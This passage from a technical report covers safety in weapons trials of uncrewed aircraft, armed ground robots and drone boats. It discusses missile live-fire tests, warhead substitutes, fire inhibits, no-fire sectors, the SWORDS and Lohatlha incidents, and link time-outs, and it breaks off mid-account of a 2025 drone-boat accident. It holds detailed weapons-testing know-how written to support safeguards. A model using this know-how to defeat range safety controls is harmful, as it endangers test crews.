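Teams can combine stages. Baykar's *Historic Trial for Bayraktar Kizilelma* (2025) describes a flight in which the Kızılelma drone carried a Gökdoğan missile under its wing during a simulated shot at a crewed F-16. The drone's radar detected the F-16 at 30 miles and passed its position and speed to the missile, and the simulation scored a direct hit. Such a flight can use a skilled human opponent because no launch is planned, but its safety depends on the missile staying on the wing. A captive round without a motor can't fly at the F-16 even if the software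 commands a launch, whereas a complete missile stays on the wing only if the switches and software work. Baykar did not say which kind it used.

Weapons testing of the YFQ-44A started with Captive Air Training Missiles, inert versions of the radar-guided AIM-120. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*, this phase was meant to check the aircraft's structure, its flight characteristics and the missile's safe separation. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that engineers then tested the data link and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. The first shot came about five months after the inert flights became public.

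The Air Force has not described a separate drop of an unpowered missile from either American aircraft. It may have skipped that stage or not announced it. The stage matters more for the YFQ-42A, which carries its missiles in an internal bay, because a missile leaving a bay has to pass through disturbed air without hitting the doors. Flight International noted that weapons integration might differ considerably between the two designs.

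Teams start with inert rounds partly because a new aircraft may crash. If it crashes with a live missile aboard, the recovery crew has to approach a damaged warhead and rocket motor. One YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in spring 2026, and the type did not fly for a month, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026).

### What officials disclosed about the four shots

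| | Kızılelma | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 29 November 2025, off Sinop on the Black Sea | 8 December 2025, Woomera, South Australia | 10 July 2026, Mojave Desert | November 2026, Mojave Desert; exact day not public |
| Target | Real jet-powered drone | Real jet-powered drone | Digital | Digital |
| Who authorised the shot | Not public | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | A human operator; name and location not public | A human operator, under programme policy; no details of this shot |
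| Warhead | Not public | Officials called the missile a "live weapon" but did not describe the warhead | Inert | Not public |
| Safeguards | A designated firing area | A test range, and an operator with safety oversight | Secluded airspace, with inert flights and data-link checks beforehand | The same as for the YFQ-44A |

General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's shot on 30 November, a date that is easy to mistake for the day of the firing. *GA-ASI and USAF launch AMRAAM from YFQ-42 weapon bay* (Felstead, 2026) gives only the month of the firing. The day of the YFQ-44A's shot comes from an official photo caption, the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026).

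A "live-fire" test does not necessarily use a live warhead. The Air Force called the July shot a "live-fire test", and Breaking Defense reported that it used a live munition. But an Air Force spokesperson said the AIM-120 was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The missile flew, so "inert" here must mean that it had a motor but no live warhead. The Air Force has not said whether instruments or a termination system replaced the warhead.

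D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, also calls the November missile "live". Neither the Air Force nor General Atomics has said which warhead it carried. An inert one seems more likely, since there was nothing for a live warhead to damage.

The Australian evidence for a live warhead is stronger but still incomplete. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that the MQ-28 "engaged and destroyed" its target, an Australian-made Phoenix drone. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) notes that tape covered the missile's variant and serial markings and that the released video does not show the hit. The trial also used an inert version, the NAIM-120, shown in photographs in TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

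A missile can destroy its target by impact alone, so a destroyed target does not prove that a warhead went off. Baykar's *Bayraktar Kizilelma Strikes with Supersonic Missile* calls the company's November 2025 shot a "direct hit". A missile that weighs 92 kg after its fuel has burned and strikes at 600 metres per second carries about 17 megajoules, as much energy as 4 kg of TNT and ample to wreck a small target drone. A range therefore has to clear an inert missile's path almost as carefully as a live one's.

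Australia and Boeing disclosed the most about who was in charge. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the MQ-28 after take-off, oversaw both safety and the engagement, and later authorised the shot. Boeing (2025) also describes a June trial in which one person aboard an E-7A controlled two real MQ-28s and a digital one against an airborne target, so the operator had some practice if the crew was the same.

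Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025) recounts how the Kızılelma detected the target and fired, but does not mention a human decision. A press release can easily leave out the operator, so the omission is not evidence that the drone acted alone. Five F-16s flew in formation with the Kızılelma during the event, one of them carrying the head of the Turkish Air Force. Baykar does not say how far the jets were from the drone or the target when the missile launched. A range safety officer would see each F-16 as a crewed aircraft that a radar-guided missile might follow by mistake.

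Accounts differ on how many missiles the Kızılelma launched in the test, and on the date. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) says it launched two in December, only one of them at a physical target. Baykar describes a single launch on 29 November. Janes also gives 29 November and shows the aircraft taking off with a missile under each wing.

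None of the four teams has published the size of its hazard area, said whether the missile or the aircraft had a termination system, or named anyone on the ground who could have stopped the shot after the operator approved it. Such safeguards may well have existed, but outsiders can't judge them. One success in one attempt is also weak evidence of reliability. By the method used earlier for termination systems, it shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%.

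### Which decision a digital target tests

A digital target exists only as data that a computer sends to the aircraft, like the simulated vehicles in the TACE trials. Both American shots used one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

In July, Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator told the YFQ-44A to engage, and the aircraft fired, the company's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense. The test team supplied the target, so the aircraft didn't have to find it or tell it apart from anything else. Once the operator had decided to attack, the software prepared and launched the missile and handled its guidance data. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, described this as executing the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

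The shot is therefore good evidence about the launch and the data link, but weak evidence about target choice and homing. An AIM-120 normally starts its flight using position updates from other sensors and later switches on its own radar. The Air Force chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details. The target wasn't physically there to return a radar echo, so the missile must have followed transmitted updates or received artificial signals instead. Finding a real jet against the ground, or through jamming, is harder.

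Digital targets reduce some of the risks of a live test. The team sets the target's path in advance, which narrows the missile's danger zone, and there is no second drone to lose control of and no target wreckage. But a missile that switches on its radar and finds nothing could lock on to a real aircraft instead, so the range has to keep chase planes out of the missile's view or disable the seeker.

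A real target can add little to a test of a system's judgement. In Australia, a crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked the Phoenix drone and shared the data with the MQ-28, and the E-7A's operator approved the attack. The MQ-28 moved into position and fired. Baykar's test went further because the Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked the target. The Kızılelma also had to avoid attacking the F-16s nearby, but Baykar has not said whether the drone's software or a person ruled them out as targets.

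To test target choice, a team needs several objects, including some the vehicle must not attack. Suppose a test includes two target drones, a friendly fighter and a simulated airliner. The team has the software propose a target, records its choice and launches nothing. If the software is right 59 times in a row, the team can be 95% confident that it is right at least 95% of the time under those conditions. Few programmes could afford to fire 59 missiles to test this. The simulated shot, the first and safest stage, can therefore produce the most evidence about target choice.

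The X-62A's HAVE HEAT flights, in which an AI agent locked on to a crewed T-38, already use part of this method. Adding aircraft that the agent should ignore would test target selection as well as tracking.

When a person approves the shot, the team should log the software's proposal before that person sees it. Otherwise analysts won't know how often the software proposed a bad target that the operator rejected, and the whole system will look sound. The log matters even for the American aircraft, which under Air Force policy may release a weapon only on a human operator's decision, because an operator in combat may have only a few seconds to notice that a proposal is wrong.

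### What changes when the warhead comes out

A telemetry kit rarely weighs the same as the warhead it replaces. Take a hypothetical missile that weighs 150 kg at launch, including 50 kg of fuel and a 20 kg warhead. Engineers swap the warhead for 12 kg of instruments, so the missile now weighs 142 kg. Ignoring drag and gravity, its motor adds this much speed:

Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ mass after the fuel has burned)

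With an exhaust speed of 2,400 metres per second, the live missile gains 973 metres per second and the lighter one gains 1,042, about 7% more. Drag then decelerates the lighter missile about 9% more at any given speed. Depending on how long it coasts, it may travel further or less far than the live missile, so its range and hazard area don't exactly match the live missile's.

The balance changes too. If the warhead sat 0.6 metres ahead of the missile's balance point, removing 8 kg there moves that point about 3.4 cm towards the tail:

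(8 × 0.6) ÷ 142 ≈ 0.034 metres

A test missile that is 8 kg lighter than the live round, with the missing mass forward of its center of gravity, is less stable and turns more quickly, so an autopilot tuned for the live round may overcorrect. Engineers can restore the weight and balance by adding 8 kg of ballast in the same place, although the missile may still resist turning slightly differently if the ballast is spread differently along its length.

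Many air-to-air missiles carry a proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead as the missile passes close to its target. If engineers leave this fuze in a telemetry round, the round can transmit the moment it triggers. The timing has to be very precise. At a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second, a fuze that triggers five milliseconds late sets off the warhead 5 metres too far along. A shot against a digital target can't test this timing, because the fuze has nothing to sense.

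Missiles also have a safe-and-arm device, which keeps the warhead from exploding until the weapon is well clear of the aircraft. If the kit replaces this device along with the warhead, the telemetry shots don't test it. If the team instead keeps the device and records when it arms, they can check that it works before anyone loads an explosive warhead.

Tests without a live warhead give only indirect evidence of lethality. Analysts take the miss distance, the angle and the fuze's timing from the telemetry, then use a model of the warhead's fragments to estimate the damage. The model is based on ground trials in which engineers set off warheads beside targets. This can be better evidence than one live shot. A live missile that destroys a drone may leave analysts unsure whether it would have destroyed a bomber, while a telemetry missile that misses by 3 metres gives them a measurement to put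 into the model. But analysts still need some live warheads to check the model against reality.

A missile without a live warhead is still not inert for the people who load it if its termination kit uses an explosive charge. Fitting a live warhead may mean removing the termination kit to make room. Unless engineers can fit both, the missile becomes more dangerous and the range loses its means of stopping it, so staff need to clear the full area that the missile could reach.

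### Surrogates for small drones and loitering munitions

A small drone that drops grenades, or a loitering munition that dives on its target, can use cheaper substitutes.

| Substitute | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marker payload, such as a bag of chalk | Where a dropped weapon lands | Fuze and explosion |
| Low-power laser with sensors on the target | Where the drone aimed, and when it fired | Fall time, wind and the release mechanism |
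| Simulated detonation, in software or with a smoke charge | Whether the weapon was close enough to do damage, according to a model | Real fragments and blast |
| Inert loitering munition | The full dive and the point of impact | Fuze and explosion |

A marker dropped in place of a real weapon should match the weapon's weight and shape, or it will fall differently. Even an inert 500 g bag dropped from 80 metres lands with up to about 390 joules of energy, enough to kill someone it hits on the head.

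Lasers allow many more runs because the drone has nothing to reload, but they can make it seem more accurate than it is. Light arrives almost instantly, while a grenade dropped from 80 metres takes about four seconds to land, long enough for a truck moving at 10 metres per second to travel 40 metres. The scoring software has to delay the shot and work out where the grenade would have landed, or it will count misses as hits.

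Simulated detonations raise a problem peculiar to autonomous vehicles. After a simulated hit, a target truck keeps driving and looks undamaged, so software that checks its own results may register a miss and attack again. That would be correct behaviour given the camera image. Testers can stop the truck, light a smoke charge on it or send the software a message that the target is destroyed. Each cue helps the test continue, but a message also removes the need for the software to assess the damage itself, which it would have to do in war.

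Some teams testing loitering munitions may prefer to end the dive early and reuse the drone. Suppose the drone dives at 40 metres per second and can pull out with a net acceleration of 2 g. It needs about 61 metres to do so, according to the pull-up formula used earlier for monitors, with a half-second delay. The team therefore can't observe the last 1.5 seconds before impact, when the target fills the camera's view and the steering corrections have to be quickest. Diving a few inert munitions into an unoccupied target lets the team observe this final phase.

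### Hung and returned weapons

A live weapon can be most dangerous to the test team when it hangs, meaning that it fails to leave the vehicle after the release command. The risks depend on the launcher. The YFQ-44A's missile left from a rail, and a rail-launched missile usually lights its motor while still attached. If it sticks, its thrust pushes the aircraft sideways. According to The Aviationist, the MQ-28's launcher pushed the missile down before its motor lit. A missile thrown down at 5 metres per second would be about 3.7 metres below the aircraft when its motor lit half a second later. If the missile sticks halfway, its motor may light right beside the aircraft, or inside it if the launcher is in an internal bay.

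Aircraft also return with live weapons when a firing is called off. If a team flies 20 sorties with a live missile and calls off the firing on a quarter of them, because a boat enters the hazard area or the target drone breaks down, the aircraft lands five times with the missile aboard. Planners should treat this as a normal part of the programme and choose the landing route, the parking place and the direction the missile will point before the first sortie.

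The ground crew loses a useful check when an aircraft has no pilot. Sergeant James Howitt, an armament technician who helped load the MQ-28's missile, told the Australian Department of Defence that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit. His team also had to develop new lifting procedures because the MQ-28 sits much lower than a Super Hornet. The crew that meets a returning drone needs another way to confirm that the weapon is safe, preferably one that doesn't depend on the software under test. Either a mechanical indicator on the launcher or a plug that physically breaks the firing circuit would work.

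The lost-link routine needs review before a vehicle carries live munitions. An armed drone that flies home after losing its link approaches the people at the airfield while its operator cannot make the weapon safe. A better routine might send it to circle over empty ground and then to a remote runway. The drone could also drop the weapon unarmed over a cleared area, unless the weapon has hung, in which case the release mechanism may already have failed. Ending the flight brings the warhead down with the wreck, so the range has to allow for an explosion at the crash site.

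Small drones leave less time to deal with a munition that fails to release. With a 15-minute battery, a quadcopter whose grenade has stuck after ten minutes must land within five, and it can't land on its legs if the grenade hangs below them. The team should prepare a sandbagged landing spot away from the crew and rehearse the landing with a dummy grenade. A one-way loitering munition may have no way to land at all. If it aborts its attack, it has to crash somewhere, and an unexploded live warhead endangers whoever goes to find it. The team has little reason to load a live warhead until the munition has aborted reliably with an inert one.

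## Stopping armed ground robots from firing

An armed ground robot operates on the same ground as the test team. An uncrewed aircraft can fly several kilometres away before anyone arms its weapon, and a monitor can send it back up into empty sky if something goes wrong. A ground robot has nowhere safer to go, and its operator often has to stay close. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a US Army officer's case against arming such robots, explains that concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal so much that an operator in a town must stay within a few dozen yards. Operators could work from another continent over a satellite link, but its half-second delay means that even a robot at walking pace travels another 18 inches before a stop command takes effect.

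Far from the gun, small aiming errors are dangerous:

Sideways error = distance × tan(aiming error)

At 4 km, an aiming error of one degree moves the impact by about 70 metres, so the gun's danger zone has to be much wider than its target. Close to the gun, the turret's speed matters more. A turret that turns at 60 degrees a second can swing from the target to someone standing 90 degrees to the side in 1.5 seconds. Drivers in the takeover studies described earlier needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take control of a car.

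The US Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), a procedure for its test centres, warns that ground robots have often made uncontrolled movements because of radio interference, mechanical failures and software design. Range staff should therefore assume that an armed robot will move unexpectedly, and make sure that its gun can't fire at anyone when that happens.

### Blocking the shot

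A fire inhibit is a device or software rule that prevents a weapon from firing unless set conditions are met. A basic one requires two actions from the operator, one to arm the gun and another to fire it, so a single bumped switch or stray signal is not enough to fire it. The two actions need separate switches and circuits, because a computer that sends both signals could send both by mistake.

A stronger inhibit cuts the power to the trigger. On many remotely fired guns an electric actuator pulls the trigger, and a range officer can hold a key or radio switch that breaks the actuator's circuit. The switch should break the circuit between the robot's computer and the actuator, so that no software command can bypass it. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists, among the problems of autonomy, a system that causes unintended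 harm in order to complete its mission, so software under test should not be able to close the firing circuit by itself.

A robot's gun can still fire after the power is cut because it stays loaded. If the trigger mechanism jams in the firing position, the gun may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. At 12 rounds a second, a 200-round belt lasts about 17 seconds and a 10-round belt less than one. A very hot barrel can also set off a round in the chamber without anyone touching the trigger, which gunners call a cook-off. Short belts limit the harm from both faults, but the team can't test a long engagement with them.

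### Limiting where the gun can point

A no-fire sector is a range of directions in which the gun must not fire. Software can enforce it by checking the turret's angle and disabling the trigger when the gun points into the sector. Mechanical stops, solid blocks in the turret's path, prevent the gun from pointing there. They still work when the computer fails, provided they are strong enough to halt a turret turning at full speed.

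A no-fire sector set in software needs a margin on each side. If the trigger takes a tenth of a second to cut out, a turret turning at 60 degrees a second moves another 6 degrees. With a possible error of one degree in the measured angle, the software has to cut the trigger 7 degrees before the gun reaches the sector. Suppose the team wants every shot to pass at least 20 metres from a crew standing ahead of the gun and off to one side. If the crew is 50 metres away, the blocked sector is about 61 degrees wide, including the margins. At 500 metres it is about 19 degrees, so moving the crew back frees 42 degrees for the test.

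Mechanical stops are less useful on a robot that drives, because they turn with its body. Suppose the stops let the gun point up to 30 degrees either side of straight ahead, and the crew stands to the robot's right. If one track jams and the robot spins 90 degrees to the right, the gun points at the crew even though the turret hasn't moved. A software sector can correct for the turn using a compass or satellite navigation, but it fails if the heading is wrong. The team can fix the robot to the ground for early shots and test firing on the move later.

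The US Army's 2008 procedure includes a test that maps every direction and elevation the gun can cover. It also suggests a three-dimensional display of the weapon's footprint, so staff can see during a run where a shot would go.

### Why stopping the wheels is not enough

Under the 2008 procedure, every ground robot being tested needs a second emergency stop, with its own power supply and no connection to the onboard computers. An independent observer must be able to trigger it, and a fail-safe mechanical device must apply the brakes. The US Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), which covers remote-controlled vehicles, adds that if a robot could injure or kill someone, staff must check this stop before any other test or training.

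These rules are mainly about a vehicle that won't stop driving. A stop that cuts the engine and applies the brakes may leave the turret powered and the gun ready to fire. Cutting all power may let a turret without its own brake swing round on a slope while the operator's screen no longer shows where it is pointing. An armed robot needs an emergency stop that also opens the firing circuit and locks the turret.

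| Fault | Cutting power to the trigger | Mechanical turret stops | Stopping the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret swings without a command | Prevents an electrical firing command from working | Limit the swing | No effect |
| Robot's body turns without a command | Prevents an electrical firing command from working | No protection, because they turn too | Ends the turn |
| Computer sends a false firing command | Blocks it | Limit the direction of the shot | No effect |
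| Trigger jams or a round cooks off | No effect | Limit the direction of the shot | No effect |

A lost control link needs a separate rule. In the 2010 procedure, staff wire the robot to its controller through a device that weakens the signal step by step until the link fails. They leave the robot disconnected for three minutes or 120% of its programmed waiting time, whichever is longer, and watch for behavior that its documents don't mention. Then they restore the link and watch again.

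An armed robot could be as dangerous when its control link returns as when the link fails, because an old firing command might still be waiting to run. Permission to fire should therefore expire within a fraction of a second after the link fails and stay expired until the operator arms the gun again. If permission lasts 0.3 seconds, a gun firing 12 rounds a second can fire up to four more rounds in that time. A shorter limit would stop the gun sooner, but would also interrupt bursts whenever the signal dropped briefly.

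### Where people stand and when they approach

Staff should stand behind the gun, preferably behind a solid barrier. If the turret can turn in a full circle, no side is safe until stops or a no-fire sector prevent the gun from firing in that direction. The 2010 procedure also requires minimum distances in front of, beside and behind the robot, based on where it could go in an uncommanded run at full throttle.

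Under the 2008 procedure, spectators stay out of the hazardous zone until staff have made the robot safe and verified that people can approach it. Staff cannot rely on the operator's screen alone to verify this. A briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists as concerns both inadvertent firing and the difficulty of knowing when an uncrewed system may be unsafe. In one of the 2010 tests, staff compare the gear, brake, power and turret positions on the screen with independent instruments and with what they can see.

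A careful team would then open the firing circuit, wait for a hot barrel to cool, and approach from the safe side. One person would block the gun mechanically, remove the ammunition, and look into the chamber, the last two being the only steps that confirm the gun is empty.

### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was a tracked robot about three feet high, with a light machine gun. According to The Washington Times (2005), it fired only when an operator up to half a mile away identified a target on video and pressed a button. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. The next year a story spread that the robots had turned their guns on American soldiers there.

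The story grew out of remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) quoted him as saying, "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move," and presented this as an apparent attempt to aim at soldiers in Iraq. In the trade press, Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported a narrower account from Fahey. He said that the turret had moved without a command and that the gun had never fired independently, but that "everybody lost confidence in it".

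The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend. Its spokeswoman said there had been only three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company fixed the first two with double soldering and duplicate circuits. Fahey later confirmed by email that the robots were still in Iraq.

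It is still unclear what moved. Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, a column from almost a decade later, reports that the robot's body moved during a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before deployment. The two versions may describe the same kind of event, because the gun turns with the body. *Popular Mechanics*, which broke the original story, later called what others had made of it a "false online rumor", in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. But the magazine also said that nobody had explained the "technical issues" that a programme official had mentioned.

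The evidence suggests that SWORDS robots made a few unintended movements before certification, but it doesn't support any claim that one fired by itself or chose to aim at a soldier. Much of this evidence comes from the manufacturer and the programme, which had reasons to defend the robot. Still, Fahey had no obvious reason to admit the movements while hiding a worse incident in the same talk.

The certified robots were never used as their designers intended. Commanders in Iraq had them weighed down with sandbags and used as fixed guns. In a statement quoted by Shay, the official, Duane Gotvald, said soldiers had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the machine gun in combat. Immobilizing a robot effectively prevents it from turning unexpectedly, but it also removes most of the reason for having a robot.

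### The Lohatlha accident

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, was in manual mode, although people still sometimes describe it as a robot that went out of control.

The defence minister, Lekota (2007), gives the fullest account of the events in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to 2 km away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row. The other seven guns had 28 crew members in total, and the burst hit 24 people.

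Reports disagree about how long the burst lasted and how many shots were fired. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second. Even 15 shots in that time would be a rate of 120 a second, which is not believable for one barrel. A third report gives eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds would have given an officer with an emergency stop very little chance to stop the gun.

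Using the gun in manual mode had removed one safeguard. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels inside boundaries that the crew had set in advance. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped it in place, so the clamp had to keep the barrels out of the no-fire sector.

Experts offered several explanations in the following weeks. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for South Africa's air defence artillery, told ITWeb that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. He suspected software and missing safety interlocks. He said he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times at trials in the 1990s. Staff had tied a rope between two steel poles to hold it, but the gun knocked the poles down. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's suggested instead that a jammed shell had ignited and set off other ammunition, sending the turret spinning. He called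 it a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new operational testing before the army accepted the guns again.

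The sheared pins make this the best-supported explanation, but the public findings don't explain what force turned the gun or why it fired. The broken part belonged to the mechanism for choosing between hand and motor drive, so the motor may have turned the gun after its crew had set it to manual.

After the board cleared the software, Young shifted the emphasis of his criticism to the gun's end-stops, which he told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, had apparently been missing. End-stops would have blocked the swing and cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. This is compatible with the board's finding, because the gun could have started swinging when a pin broke and kept swinging because it had no end-stops. Outsiders can't settle the question from the inquiry. A ministry spokesman told the Mail & Guardian that the government was unlikely to release the whole report, and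 Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that an opposition politician was still demanding it under a later minister.

Two days before the accident, another battery had completed the same exercise, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns. Nothing in that record indicated a worn pin. A range can treat a repaired gun as a new one instead of relying on such records. Staff would stop the whole row, move the neighbouring crews behind cover, and turn the unloaded gun against its stops before anyone fired it.

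### When software aims the gun

Newer armed robots use more software, but reports often leave its role unclear. The OECD's *US Army Tests AI-Powered Armed Robot Dogs in Middle East* (2024), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes four-legged robots with rifles taking part in anti-drone exercises at the Red Sands centre in Saudi Arabia. It records no harm but mentions the risk of malfunction. "AI-powered" could mean that software controlled the robot's walking, aimed the rifle or decided when to fire, and each of these uses needs different safeguards.

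| What the software does | Who fires | Main added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond carrying out commands | Operator | Uncommanded movement or a lost link |
| Drives the robot | Operator | The body turns while the gun is armed |
| Aims at a target the operator chose | Operator | The aim jumps to something else |
| Chooses the target, aims and fires | Software | Anything in the permitted sector could become a target |

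The Army's 2008 procedure expected many armed robots to combine automatic driving with a remotely controlled gun, as in the second row. The third row is harder to make safe than it looks, because the person who presses the trigger only approves a target, and the software still decides where the barrel points when each round leaves. If a small drone passes 20 metres from the gun at 20 metres per second, the barrel has to turn at about 57 degrees a second to follow it, and a one-second burst could spread over more than 50 degrees. The fire inhibit therefore has to check the barrel's actual direction throughout the burst.

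A gun that shoots at drones also needs a lower limit on elevation, so that it can't follow a descending drone into the crew. With a limit of 10 degrees, the gun can't hit a drone flying below about 18 metres at a distance of 100 metres, or below about 53 metres at 300 metres. Soldiers may most need the gun to stop these low approaches. The team can test them without ammunition by recording where the software aims, or with live rounds if the drone approaches over an empty part of the range.

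Before American soldiers use an armed ground robot in a test, the Army issues a safety release, which lists the robot's hazards, operating limits and precautions. The release covers one event or a fixed period. A robot ready for regular service gets a safety confirmation, which has no end date. The tests needed for either document depend partly on how people control the robot, where they stand, and how reliably staff can make it safe. Testers must also document each software update and repeat earlier tests on it, which is very important when an update changes how the gun aims. In 2008 the Army had not yet written its procedure for testing software that finds targets by itself.

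The use of armed ground robots in war has advanced faster than these procedures. In summer 2025 a Ukrainian Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction against Russian attacks for 45 days. Drones overhead found the attackers and sent their positions to a remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). This is good evidence that a remotely controlled gun can be useful for weeks at a time, but weak evidence about safety near friendly troops, because the robot was holding ground that infantry would otherwise have had to occupy.

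### The dispute over arming robots

Shay argued in 2010 that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan, even with a human operator. Soldiers there could hardly tell fighters from civilians, and Shay thought a robot's operator would be more likely to break the laws of war. Unarmed robots already searched buildings and tunnels ahead of soldiers, although their operators had to stay nearby. Shay accepted that an armed robot might save lives by shooting back, but thought it could cause more problems than it solved.

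Responding to the Army's caution over SWORDS, Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, said that a mobile weapon that can't move might as well be on a tripod. He said the Army wanted tactics for using the robots safely, but nobody could develop them without enough robots to train with. He had a point about movement, since sandbagged guns produce no evidence about how a moving one behaves. But soldiers can gather that evidence on a range, with inert rounds and a locked trigger, without taking the robots to war. Such trials would not answer Shay's objection about civilians, which concerns the operator's judgement more than the machine's reliability.

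Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years, which gave developers their own reason to accept strict safeguards. SWORDS had no such accident, but the Army never built the 80 more robots it had a requirement for. Almost a decade after the first three reached Iraq, the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory.

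## Trials of uncrewed boats and submarines

An uncrewed boat drifts after its engine stops, whereas a ground robot usually stays in place. Wind and current can carry the boat out of the test area or onto rocks, and even at one knot it moves 1.9 km in an hour. It remains an obstacle until somebody collects it.

### Sharing the sea

In a country's own waters, the authorities can usually close an area for a trial. Further out, other ships have a right to pass, so the range publishes a notice to mariners giving the place and times, in addition to using radio warnings and patrol boats. Cargo ship crews normally check these notices when planning a voyage, but people in hired motorboats probably don't, so staff have to search the exclusion area before each run and stop the run if anyone enters.

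The international collision regulations were written for vessels with people aboard. They require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. Cameras, radar and microphones can do part of this, but it is unsettled how far they satisfy the rule when nobody is aboard. A trial team can avoid the question by putting a human lookout on the drone boat or on a boat beside it.

Other skippers also expect a vessel to follow the rules. When two powerboats cross, the one that sees the other on its right gives way, and the second boat holds its course. An uncrewed boat can cause a collision if its software swerves when the boat should hold its course. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, but the rules exempt most boats under 12 metres. A small uncrewed boat that has broken down may look as if it is waiting.

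### Stopping a boat

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Command the engine to neutral over the control link | Keeps power for lights, radio and steering | May rely on the software that has failed |
| Cut the fuel or ignition through a separate receiver | Works without the autonomy software | A boat with a waterjet also loses its steering |
| Cut the engine when the link times out | Needs no command | The boat keeps going until the time runs out |
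| Hold position or circle slowly | Prevents drifting | Needs a working engine and a correct position |
| Person aboard takes the controls | Needs no radio link | Puts that person at risk |

With a link time-out, a device on the boat cuts the engine if the control signal stops for longer than a set time. At 40 knots a boat covers about 21 metres each second, so it travels about 100 metres before a five-second time-out cuts the engine. If drag then slows the boat by an average of 2 metres per second squared, it travels about another 106 metres before stopping.

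| Time-out | Distance to stop from 20 knots | Distance to stop from 40 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 m | 130 m |
| 5 seconds | 80 m | 210 m |
| 15 seconds | 180 m | 410 m |

A very short time-out can be less safe than a longer one. Waves can block a low antenna for a second or two, so a boat with a one-second limit would keep stopping, perhaps in front of another boat. A safety officer can press a stop button before the time-out expires, but with the 2.7-second average reaction time from the studies of car drivers, the boat still travels about 160 metres before stopping. If waves hide a kayak until it is 150 metres away, neither method can stop the boat in time.

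Many teams send a chase boat with the drone. Its crew can spot a kayak that the cameras miss, warn other vessels, press the stop button and tow the drone home. The chase boat needs to be nearly as fast as the drone and to keep its distance, since a drone that turns towards it at 40 knots covers 500 metres in 24 seconds. The chase boat also changes the test, because the drone's collision-avoidance software has to treat it as traffic.

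### The 2025 accidents off California

In summer 2025 the US Navy had two accidents while testing small, fast drone boats. The boats included the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), made by BlackSea Technologies, which the Navy was testing with control software from other companies.

The first accident happened on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor marina. Katrina Manson describes it in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support boats were towing GARCs out to sea with the engines in neutral and the autonomy switched off. One GARC, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, switched into autonomous mode. The software required the GARC to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but the GARC was tied to a towboat.

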